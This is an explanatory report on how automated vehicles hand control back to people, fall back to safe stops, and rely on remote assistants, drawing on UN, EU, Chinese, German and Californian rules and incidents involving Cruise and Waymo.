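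The other text is Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 treaty that also governs No. 157. It was still a draft in early December 2026. The Secretary-General received it on 28 July, and the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July. The regulation "will be considered as adopted" unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months of the notification. If adopted, it will come into force at the end of January 2027, except for countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet. UN News expected the new rules to take effect within about a month of the vote, which does not fit this procedure.

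The new texts cover features that rely on a fallback user and features that do not, a distinction that affects how the system may respond to a difficult situation. A guidance proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs deals with instructions from a "road safety agent", such as a police officer directing traffic. A feature labelled ADSF-1 may respond by transferring control to its fallback user. The proposal also allows remote intervention or letting the officer drive the vehicle. If a feature has no fallback user, most of a takeover specification does not apply, and the system must handle the fallback itself.

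The drafters also included where a person is looking. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a May 2026 edit to No. 185 that refers to gaze directed to the area relevant to the driving task, and the global regulation received similar wording. This is broader than No. 157, which names the road ahead and the mirrors. It could suit a vehicle whose driver relies on camera screens, but a testing body would first have to agree with the manufacturer on which areas are relevant.

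The greatest change is in how a manufacturer shows that its system is safe. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after sale than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in the conditions it was designed for. For a takeover, the manufacturer would have to argue that its warning and time budget work for the people who will use the car. The texts still include some figures. Another edit in May, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, added a deceleration of 4 m/s² to an annex entry on fallback.

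Much will depend on how authorities interpret these general requirements. A guidance document is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also notes that the drafting group has asked for permission to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### China's mandatory standard

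China is moving ahead with Level 3 systems, while BMW and Mercedes dropped theirs in early 2026. In December 2025, China's industry ministry admitted two models to pilots in designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing, one for congested city roads and the other for fast roads, as 武 reports. The user must respond to a takeover request within a prescribed time.

The first compulsory Chinese standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, followed on 30 July 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024 and covers passenger and freight vehicles, according to TechNode. The fullest English summary is in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide whose compiler used language models and warns that it is not authoritative. According to the guide, a Level 3 car must monitor whether its user can take over, and the manufacturer must provide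 users with information and training. The summary does not specify how much time the user must be given to take over.

In the Chinese ministry's view, the standard covers all the core technical requirements of the global regulation and adds national ones. It uses a similar benchmark, a "qualified and attentive driver", and requires a safety file. Inspectors review the file, then confirm its claims through third-party tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. China thus combines the safety-case approach with outside testing, which American consumer advocates and carmakers disagree about.

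### Fixed numbers or performance goals

A technician can check most of the timings in Regulation No. 157 with a stopwatch. For example, the warning must grow stronger within four seconds of the takeover request, and the system must wait ten seconds before it starts to stop the vehicle. Because these timings are fixed, manufacturers know what to build, owners can learn what to expect, and investigators can compare a record of the event with the rule.

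The same numbers apply however dense the traffic is and however alert the person is. Yet in the 2025 simulator experiment by Liang, Calvert and van Lint, people given a fixed seven seconds took over worse in denser traffic. Passing the timing test is also weak evidence that people take over safely. A car can meet both timings but detect the cones only at 90 metres, too late for its user to drive round them.

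A performance goal can allow for these differences, but only if somebody can measure it. The new global regulation requires a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". When NHTSA invited comments on the draft, the consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) wrote that the comparison was insufficient without objective criteria for evaluating it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, supported adopting the regulation but pointed out that it defined no baseline for the human driver. The Alliance preferred measurable tests based on particular scenarios.

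The benchmark of a competent human driver is even less useful for takeovers, because it describes how well the system should drive, and a human driver never has to hand control of a moving car to someone who is watching a film. A goal for takeovers has to be about how the person responds, such as the share of users who fail to take control in time under stated conditions.

Such a goal takes many trials to test. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one user in 1,000 responds too late, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 independent takeovers with no late responses. By comparison, the 129 studies pooled by Zhang and colleagues had 4,556 participants in total. A manufacturer could hardly repeat a 3,000-takeover test for each age group, traffic density and activity before a car goes on sale, so much of the evidence would have to come from cars already on the road.

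Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree about how to check that evidence. Consumer Reports wants safety cases to be independently assessed so that they do not become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants incident reports to include the distance driven under automation and whether the system had issued a request to intervene. The Alliance objects to regulating manufacturers' internal processes, argues that third-party review does not remove subjectivity, and warns against duplicating existing reports.

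The Alliance has a point about subjectivity, since two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same takeover study. This is a reason to fix the target and test conditions in advance, but the manufacturer's own judgement is subjective too. Consumer Reports' proposal would help, but the failure rate cannot be calculated from incident reports alone, because it also depends on the total number of takeover requests, the great majority of which end uneventfully.

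The most workable specification would probably set fixed numbers for what the machine does and performance goals for how people respond. The machine's signals and waiting times should be the same in every test, so a fixed limit suits them. People's responses vary, so the specification should set a maximum share of late responses and use monitoring to check that it is not exceeded. Regulation No. 157 already includes exact timings and a general duty to provide "sufficient time", but it does not state how many people must manage to take over for the time to count as sufficient.

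### A specification for the lane closure

Suppose the map shows the closure to the car approaching the cones at 100 km/h, but may misplace it by 50 metres. The request then has to come 424 metres before the mapped position of the cones: 278 for the ten seconds, 96 for the stop and 50 for the map error.

| What happens | Time after the request | Distance left to the cones |
|---|---|---|
| Film stops; sound and picture of hands on a steering wheel | 0 s | 424 m |
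| Stronger warning, including vibration | 4 s at the latest | 313 m |
| Nobody has taken over; automatic stop begins at 4 m/s² | 10 s | 146 m |
| Car is stationary | 17 s | about 50 m |

Before asking the person to take over, the car continuously checks that they are in the seat, belted and awake. It accepts a takeover when the person steers deliberately, uses the dedicated control, brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel, or holds the wheel while looking at the road or mirrors. The person becomes the driver when the automation switches off and the display shows that it is off.

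The specification also needs a target for how reliably people respond, for example that no more than 2% of the slowest group tested should fail to respond before the automatic stop begins. On the log-normal curve for older people who had been reading, about 1.2% would take longer than ten seconds. If the map is accurate, someone who responds just before the stop begins still has 5.3 seconds at full speed, which is more than the four seconds allowed earlier for getting round the cones. Making the request much earlier would give people more time, but would also produce more requests for closures that workers have already cleared.

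If the closure is not on the map, the car can follow the same sequence only if its sensors recognise the closure from 374 metres away, a distance that excludes the allowance for map error. The car can reduce that distance by slowing down during the request. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² to 60 km/h and holds that speed until the ten seconds are up, it needs 232 metres, including the final stop.

A car with the minimum sensor range of 90 metres could hold its speed for the full ten seconds and then stop in time only if it were travelling at 29 km/h or less. At 100 km/h, it has to start braking almost as soon as it detects the cones, and the person in the seat may have nothing useful to do until it has stopped.

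## What should the vehicle do if nobody takes over?

If the person in the Level 3 car is still watching the film ten seconds after the takeover request, the car has to deal with the lane closure alone. Slowing down and driving on for a while, leaving the motorway, or stopping on the hard shoulder may be safer than stopping where it is.

### Five fallbacks, from mild to abrupt

No rule sets one order of fallbacks for every vehicle, but a sensible designer would have the vehicle choose the highest option in this table that it can complete.

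| Fallback | When it is the right choice | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced speed or function | The problem is mild, and the vehicle can still do the whole driving task at a lower speed | Steering, braking, power and enough sensing for the lower speed, with backups in case of a second fault |
| Leave at the next exit | The vehicle cannot finish the trip but can drive safely for some minutes more | Steering, braking, power, all-round sensing, map and position |
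| Stop on the shoulder | The exit is too far, and a clear shoulder is within reach | Steering, braking, power, and sensing ahead, beside and behind |
| Stop in lane | There is no usable shoulder, or changing lane is too risky | Braking, power, some forward sensing and enough steering to stay in lane |
| Brake hard at once | A collision is imminent, or the vehicle is about to lose its steering or sensing | Braking and the power it needs |

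The mildest option is for the car to keep driving, but slowly enough to stop within its sensor range. Suppose heavy rain cuts that range to 40 metres, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². It can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 58 km/h or less. That speed is dangerous on a fast motorway because other drivers approach quickly from behind, so the car should probably leave at the next exit.

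The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) related the vehicle's behaviour to its surroundings and its own condition. ISO standard 23793-1 (2024) distinguishes stopping in the traffic lane from stopping on the shoulder for light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. It bases the choice on the state of the vehicle and the traffic, and specifies when a vehicle may switch from one to the other partway through.

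### Equipment that survives the first failure

A fallback is useless if the fault that triggers it also disables the equipment it needs. If the power steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort, but a sleeping user cannot. Designers therefore use redundancy, which means providing a second way to do the same job. A car might have two brake actuators, two sets of windings in the steering motor and two power supplies. For sensing, designers often combine different technologies, because fog that obscures one camera's view will also obscure a second camera's, while radar may still work.

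A second device helps only if it fails independently of the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two power supplies fails once in 100,000 hours and a fallback takes 20 seconds. The chance that one fails and the other fails by coincidence during the fallback is about one in a trillion per hour of driving. But if 1% of failures have a shared cause, such as water in a common connector, the car loses both supplies about once in ten million hours, roughly 90,000 times as often as it would by coincidence.

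The 2026 UN texts leave the design to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment proposed in June would have manufacturers describe how a feature responds to failures. Possible responses include redundancy, diverse systems and removing some automated functions.

### The stop in European and UN rules

Regulation No. 157 calls the automatic stop a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until it stops or the driver takes over. Once stopped, it may not drive off without human input, and the user can switch the automation back on only after restarting the vehicle. Systems that run above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes, which gives the car a chance of reaching the shoulder.

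The 4 m/s² braking limit protects the people behind. Suppose a driver following at 100 km/h takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². To avoid a collision, that driver needs a gap of about 11 metres if the car in front brakes at 4 m/s², and 49 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s². Someone following one second behind, at 28 metres, would stop safely in the first case but hit the car in the second.

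Vehicles that need no fallback user come under different rules in the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated parking. Some of these vehicles have a driving seat, but control may pass between human and machine only while the vehicle is stationary. Because nobody can take over while the vehicle is moving, the machine has to complete every fallback.

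The regulation requires a minimal risk manoeuvre when the vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain or suffers a failure that prevents it from driving. A lesser fault requires only a safe response, such as driving more slowly. The vehicle must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and stop "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road. It may brake harder after a severe failure. If the brakes or steering are damaged, the vehicle must adapt the manoeuvre to what they can still do.

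Even braking at 4 m/s² is harsh for some passengers. In normal driving, the same regulation limits vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers to 2.4 m/s², though it allows harder braking when an emergency justifies it. From 30 km/h, braking at 2.4 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² adds only about six metres to the stopping distance, so there is little reason for a shuttle that detects trouble early to brake harder.

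Once stopped, the vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. If it has stopped in an awkward place, an operator on board may request that it move slowly, at up to 6 km/h, to a better place nearby. A remote operator may do the same if it is safe.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left these fallback rules unchanged and added rules for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. A parking car must go directly to a minimal risk condition if it detects misuse or damage to itself. It need not do so if it briefly appears to have left its domain because of a positioning error. Without this exception, a brief satellite positioning error could make a car stop and block the ramp of a multi-storey car park.

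### From "minimal" to "mitigated" risk

A car stopped in the fast lane at night is plainly not in the safest state possible, although the term "minimal risk condition" suggests that it is. J3016 allows the condition to vary with the failure, the domain and the circumstances at the time. In a post on the term's ambiguity, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed separate definitions for an "attainable" condition, which is the state a vehicle can reach given its constraints, and an "expected" one.

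The 2026 UN texts use "mitigated risk condition" instead. This term is more accurate because it means only that the vehicle has reduced the risk, but that also makes the condition easier to satisfy. The performance requirements specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. A proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and possibly the hazard lights. Its examples of end states are a stop in lane, a stop on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, and driving to the nearest parking space.

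The 4 m/s² figure in the annex to these texts is probably the maximum deceleration for ordinary stops, as it is in the European rules, because GlobalAutoRegs describes the June changes to the annex entry as setting out deceleration limits.

The drafters disagreed about whether features without a fallback user should meet the same standard as those with one. Draft guidance had suggested that features without one could meet a lower standard. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected that these features never rely on a fallback user, even when people are in the vehicle. After leaving its domain, either type of feature must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules.

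SAE's experts have the better argument. When a car with a fallback user stops in a live lane, the person in the driving seat may wake up and move it. An empty vehicle stays there until help arrives, which is a reason to expect more of its fallback. According to GlobalAutoRegs, other experts recommended dropping the draft explanation of end states on 30 April 2026 because the group had not fully explored how the two types would differ. The later UNECE proposal restored most of the text but left out one paragraph.

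The reporting rules also have a gap. Manufacturers are expected to report when a vehicle needs to reach a mitigated risk condition but fails to. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE's experts pointed out that the text does not require a report when the vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place, and does not define an unsafe place. A stop just beyond a blind bend could therefore count as a successful fallback in the manufacturer's figures.

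### Could the car fall back to driver assistance?

Germany and the United Kingdom proposed another option on 3 December 2025, which was to let an ADS fall back to assisted driving under human supervision (GlobalAutoRegs, *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, 2025). By May 2026, the drafting group had listed "ADS to ADAS transitions" (from automated driving to driver assistance) among the existing items to amend or improve, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The question was therefore still open shortly before the June vote.

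The argument for the idea, as for the staged handover that Gold and colleagues studied, is that the driver does not have to take on the whole task at once. A car that loses one sensor on an empty motorway may still be able to hold its lane well under supervision. Switching off lane-keeping could make the takeover worse, and so could stopping the car when an alert person was ready to watch the road.

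The objection is that people may not notice that their role has changed, since Level 2 and Level 3 can feel alike from the driving seat. The UN rules for driver assistance, as published by EUR-Lex, allow for the possibility that these systems will not always follow the traffic rules, because the driver is supposed to stay involved and compensate. A driver who wrongly believes that the car is still driving itself will not do so.

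Both arguments assume that somebody has responded. Driver assistance needs a supervisor, so it cannot replace a stop when the user is asleep. A workable version would let the car switch to assistance only after the person has deliberately agreed to supervise and is watching the road, and the car would still be able to come to a full stop if their attention lapsed. Regulators would also need evidence that people in the car understood the change, and the simulator studies of abrupt takeovers cannot provide it.

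### When pulling over does the harm

Stopping on a railway crossing, in a smoke-filled tunnel or across the entrance to a fire station makes things worse. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that the fallback manoeuvre itself can injure someone.

A car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane, operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Cruise commissioned an inquiry from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

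It then moved off again. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over out of the traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), before its final stop. She was seriously injured. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something, and would not have driven on without investigating.

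Cruise's rule that its car should leave a live lane after a collision was reasonable, but it didn't fit this situation. Leaving the lane usually protects everyone after a glancing blow from the side. Cruise later recalled 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a collision in more cases.

The European rules might not have prevented this. After an accident, the vehicle must "aim to stop" and then aim to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must not resume normal operation until checks confirm that it is in a safe state, but pulling over is arguably part of the fallback rather than normal operation. A clearer rule would forbid any movement after a collision until the vehicle or a person has confirmed that nobody is under or against the vehicle. This would sometimes leave a damaged car stationary in a live lane, but other drivers can usually see it.

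### Closures the car does not recognise

Every fallback described so far depends on the vehicle detecting that it has a problem. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to drive around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

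The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), it now called the freeway operations an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". A passenger described one such ride in ABC7 San Francisco's *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (2026). He saw signs, lights and cones, and said the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away".

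None of these accounts establishes what the software detected, or whether Waymo counts such closures as outside its operating domain. A car might miss the cones, or detect them and misjudge which side to pass. In either case it would not start a fallback, so redundant brakes and a carefully chosen stopping place would not help. California therefore wants Waymo to show that its cars can detect construction zones as well as respond to them.

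Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. That is strong evidence about typical driving, most of which involves no closures. A car could therefore make the same mistake at every unfamiliar arrangement of cones and still have an excellent average.

In this hypothetical example, effort is better spent on recognising closures than on making the fallback more reliable. If a car recognises 99% of closures and completes 99.9% of the fallbacks it starts, it mishandles about 1.1% of closures. Making recognition ten times more reliable reduces that to 0.2%, compared with 1.0% for the same improvement in the fallback.

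The ISO standard on these stops does not cover methods for detecting that one is needed, but the EU regulation requires a vehicle to recognise the edge of its domain and anticipate leaving it. The regulation's list of conditions to recognise includes rain, fog and lane markings. Roadworks appear instead among the events that a vehicle must detect and handle within its domain. A manufacturer that excludes roadworks from the domain must still make the car able to recognise them, so that it can stay out.

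One partial remedy is a separate monitor that checks for signs of trouble, such as lane lines that don't match the map or all the other cars moving over. The monitor will also raise false alarms, and each unnecessary stop on a motorway is risky, so its sensitivity has to be a compromise between missing real trouble and stopping too often.

### A lane stop or a shoulder stop?

Suppose the car approaching the cones has recognised the closure, but nobody has answered the takeover request. It cannot drive through the closure, even slowly, so it has to leave the motorway or stop. If there is no exit before the cones, it has to stop in its lane or on the shoulder.

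A designer can compare the two by multiplying the probability of each kind of collision by its severity, then adding up the results. The figures below are invented. Severity runs from 1 for dented bodywork to 100 for a death, and the car stands still for ten minutes.

| Risk | Lane stop | Shoulder stop |
|---|---|---|
| Collision while slowing or moving over | 0.1% × 10 = 0.01 | 0.2% × 20 = 0.04 |
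| Another vehicle hits the stationary car | 1% × 50 = 0.50 | 0.1% × 50 = 0.05 |
| Expected harm | 0.51 | 0.09 |

On these figures, stopping on the shoulder is more than five times safer than stopping in the lane, even though moving over is riskier than slowing down in lane. Stopping in the lane can be safer if the car cannot properly detect what is beside and behind it. For example, if a failed side radar raises the chance of a collision while moving over to 3%, the shoulder stop scores 0.65 and the lane stop is better. The two stops score the same when that chance is 2.3%.

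The length of the stop also matters. If the user wakes up and drives off after one minute, the chance of another vehicle hitting the car falls to a tenth, and the scores become 0.06 for the lane and 0.045 for the shoulder.

Reaching the shoulder also takes more room. If the car indicates for three seconds and takes five more to move over, it covers 222 metres at 100 km/h, but under the earlier specification it has only 146 metres left when the ten seconds run out. It can make room by slowing to 60 km/h while it waits for the user. The whole sequence then takes 366 metres, or 416 with the 50-metre allowance for map error, which just fits within the 424 metres between the request and the mapped cones.

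The resulting decision table puts emergencies first. Throughout the takeover request and after it, the car checks the rows from the top and follows the first one that applies. It can use the exit, shoulder and lane stops only after the ten seconds are up.

| What the car finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| It has been in a collision | Stops and stays put until a check shows that nobody is underneath or against it |
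| It has too little room to stop at 4 m/s², or is about to lose its brakes, steering or sensing | Brakes at once, as hard as necessary |
| It can safely reach an exit before the cones | Leaves the motorway and parks |
| It can reach a clear shoulder, with less than a 2.3% chance of a collision on the way | Moves over and stops at up to 4 m/s², with hazard lights on |
| None of the above | Stops in lane at up to 4 m/s², with hazard lights on |

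A real manufacturer would have to replace the 2.3% with a figure based on crash data for the road and time of day. It would also need to plan for what happens after the stop. If the user is ill and the car has stopped in its lane, Regulation No. 157 does not let it drive away by itself, and on the invented figures every further ten minutes there adds about 0.5 to the expected harm.

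## What can a remote human take over?

A car that has stopped in its lane with nobody awake inside may still be linked to a person in an office. Driverless taxi companies depend on such people every day. Most of these workers respond to help requests from the cars but never steer them, and the cars continue to drive themselves.

### Advising, driving and watching

Whether the remote human becomes the driver depends on who controls the vehicle's motion. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, defines two of the roles below. The DMV aligned both definitions with J3016, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

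| Role | What the human does | Who controls the motion | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Watches the vehicle's status, position and connection | ADS | ADS |
| Remote assistance | Gives information or advice, sets a new goal, or tells the vehicle to stop | ADS | ADS |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes, accelerates or changes gear in real time | Human | Remote human |

When a remote assistant suggests a way round a row of cones, the ADS still chooses the speed and watches for workers. A remote driver does both of these tasks, so California sets stricter requirements for remote drivers. They need a state permit and must have held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in that time. A remote assistant needs only training and a valid licence.

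Waymo told Congress that a few of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) to leave a traffic lane, but have never done so outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo does not call this remote driving, but California's definition could cover it because a person who sets a car moving has some control over its acceleration. Tesla's staff can drive its cars remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a comparison of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

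According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote assistants do not monitor vehicles continuously and respond only when a car requests help. A car that fails to recognise a road closure will not request help before driving into it, so remote assistance cannot make up for that failure.

### Delay, lost links and a narrow view

Waymo puts its median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for American offices and 250 for those abroad. About half of its remote assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). For a remote driver the delay occurs twice, because the video has to reach the driver and the command has to reach the car. With 250 milliseconds each way, a car travels about 14 metres at 100 km/h, or about two at 10 mph, not counting the driver's reaction time.

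Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no established delay limit for remote assistance. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds. Tesla gave none, and its omission matters more than the others because its staff may drive vehicles remotely.

A quarter-second delay is trivial when a stationary car needs advice, because the car waits much longer for an assistant. The delay matters more when the scene is changing, because the assistant may approve a manoeuvre that was safe when the car sent the image but no longer is.

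The link can also fail completely. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach an assistant in time. For driverless test vehicles, California requires a backup communications network and a description of what the ADS can do without the link. A moving vehicle therefore needs a fallback that works without a remote human.

Even with a good connection, an assistant sees only what the vehicle sends. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant, though all seven companies assured the senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. One incident cannot show how common such errors are, and every company refused to disclose how often its staff intervene. A car usually requests help because it cannot reliably identify what its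 sensors detect, so it is least able to recognize a wrong answer at those times.

### How many cars can one person help?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A remote driver can drive only one car at a time, but an assistant can move on to another car as soon as a request is settled. Waymo told Markey in a letter, quoted by The Verge, that most interactions last "only seconds".

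If *c* assistants each take *S* seconds per request, they can handle at most 3,600*c*/*S* requests an hour. If *S* is 30 seconds, for illustration, seventy assistants can handle up to 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per car when the whole fleet is out.

Waiting starts before the staff reach that limit, because requests arrive unevenly. The standard queueing formula, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, gives the average wait as

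*W* = *C* × *S* / (*c* − *a*)

where *a* is the average number of busy assistants and *C* is the chance that a request finds all of them busy. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long.

| Requests an hour | Share of staff time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 36% | Practically none |
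| 7,500 | 89% | 1 second |
| 8,250 | 98% | 20 seconds |
| More than 8,400 | 100% | Grows for as long as the demand lasts |

A large shared pool of remote operators responds quickly until almost all of them are busy, and then waiting times rise sharply. Months of quick responses are therefore weak evidence of how the pool will cope with a surge in requests.

If 500 cars send requests at the same moment and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, the last car waits three and a half minutes. The wait rises to 14 minutes if the situation is unfamiliar and each request takes two minutes.

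A lasting disruption is worse because the same cars need help repeatedly. In a city without traffic lights, 1,000 cars might each need help three times per hour of driving, for two minutes each time. They would make 3,000 requests an hour if all of them kept driving, but 70 assistants can handle only 2,100. The queue eventually levels off because waiting cars reach no new junctions. About 700 cars are then driving, 70 are getting help and 230 are waiting, for six and a half minutes on average. This assumes that no other city needs the assistants.

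### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their requests came in a "concentrated spike", a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

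Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a hearing in March, adds that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars obstructed crews responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

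That account refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure almost certainly counts stops rather than individual cars. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, describes it as nearly 1,600 stoppages, and one car could stop several times.

The long holds on the emergency line fit Waymo's explanation that it had too few people to handle the surge. It is less clear how many of the stops the backlog caused. Waymo told the state's utilities regulator in a filing that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and that only a manual review of each one could show whether the car had needed help.

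Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. It has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. By the March hearing, it had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to put the most urgent problems first. It would not tell the city its ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would have more capacity.

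Having the cars ask less often is probably the most effective of these changes. If the 1,000 imaginary cars asked half as often, about 50 assistants would be busy and the queue would almost disappear. But assistants may have caught real mistakes in some of the confirmations, so Waymo would need to know how often they answered "no".

Triage changes which cars wait longest but does not shorten the average wait. If 20 of the 230 queueing cars were blocking emergency vehicles and moved to the front of the queue, each would reach an assistant within about 35 seconds. But a triage system also has to track which cars are in each other's way. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. This makes it hard to clear a street by treating each car's request separately, because the car at the back can't use an answer until the one in front has moved.

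### Germany's technical supervisor

Since 2021, sections 1d to 1l of Germany's Road Traffic Act have allowed vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas under remote "technical supervision" (*Technische Aufsicht*). The supervisor must be a natural person, whereas British law gives the equivalent duties to a licensed company. The supervisor does not drive and need not watch each journey continuously.

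If the vehicle can pass the cones only by crossing a solid line, it would have to break a traffic rule to continue, so section 1e requires it to put itself into a minimal-risk state first. It then proposes manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them. The supervisor decides whether to release one, and the vehicle carries it out. If the supervisor prescribes a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must reject it and stay safe by itself.

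The vehicle must also enter a minimal-risk state on its own if it reaches the limits of its system or approved area, a fault impairs its driving, or the radio link breaks. An amendment by a Bundestag committee defined this state as a standstill that either the vehicle or the supervisor may bring about at the safest possible place.

Under Section 1f, the supervisor must also switch the system off immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, assess the vehicle's status signals, and take any measures that safety requires. When a vehicle has stopped in a minimal-risk state, the supervisor must contact the people inside without delay. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must make sure that somebody performs these tasks. The Bundestag's research service lists the supervisor as a new party that can be held liable, so a person who is not the driver may have to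 answer for a bad decision.

Because the vehicle stops before requesting help, a slow answer delays traffic but does not leave a moving vehicle without guidance. San Francisco's problem could still occur, since these sections set no response time in seconds and no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. The duty to remove a stopped vehicle from the road without delay is also contentious. Bitkom, the digital industry association, asks in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) for a practical reading of this duty, in line with the rules for ordinary vehicles.

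### California's rules for operators

Under California's 2026 rules, operators of light vehicles must, from 1 July, staff a dedicated line for emergency services and answer within 30 seconds. A firefighter beside the car must be able to reach remote staff just as fast through a voice link. Whoever answers must know the car's situation. Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the firefighter move it, or make it move as the firefighter directs.

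Emergency officials can also order cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet, but this deadline doesn't cover how long the cars take to leave.

The rules also don't limit how long a car may wait for an assistant. A company must describe how it assigns requests and decides how many people to have on duty, but the state sets no ratio of assistants to cars. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to commercial fleets. According to the State Assembly's briefing, the department has confirmed that a foreign driving licence is enough for an assistant. Markey's office considers this a safety risk, while Waymo says that it trains its overseas staff on local road rules. Neither side provides error rates for overseas and domestic staff, which would help to settle the matter.

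Companies must now report "immobilizations", meaning stops in a traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away. The 63 retrievals in San Francisco would probably count, but a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes until an assistant answers, then drives on, would not. The state may therefore learn little about queues for remote help from these reports.

Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car with no driver to ticket commits a traffic violation. This power starts on 1 July 2026 according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), although the Assembly's briefing gives 1 January. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the department, or 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous.

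A notice carries no set penalty, and police do not have to send the department a copy, so the state depends on manufacturers to report themselves. The notice covers violations in autonomous mode, so the company would receive it even if a remote assistant's bad advice led to the violation.

### Instructions from police and other road-safety agents

An officer's hand signal may contradict the lane markings, the traffic light or the map. The UN guidance proposal on road-safety agents lets a manufacturer use remote intervention or allow the officer to drive. It also gives examples of what a vehicle has to understand. GlobalAutoRegs lists instructions to pull over, give way, stop after a collision, move out of the way, avoid a particular road and not overtake. These instructions may come through lights, sirens, spoken messages, written signs or the light bar on a police car.

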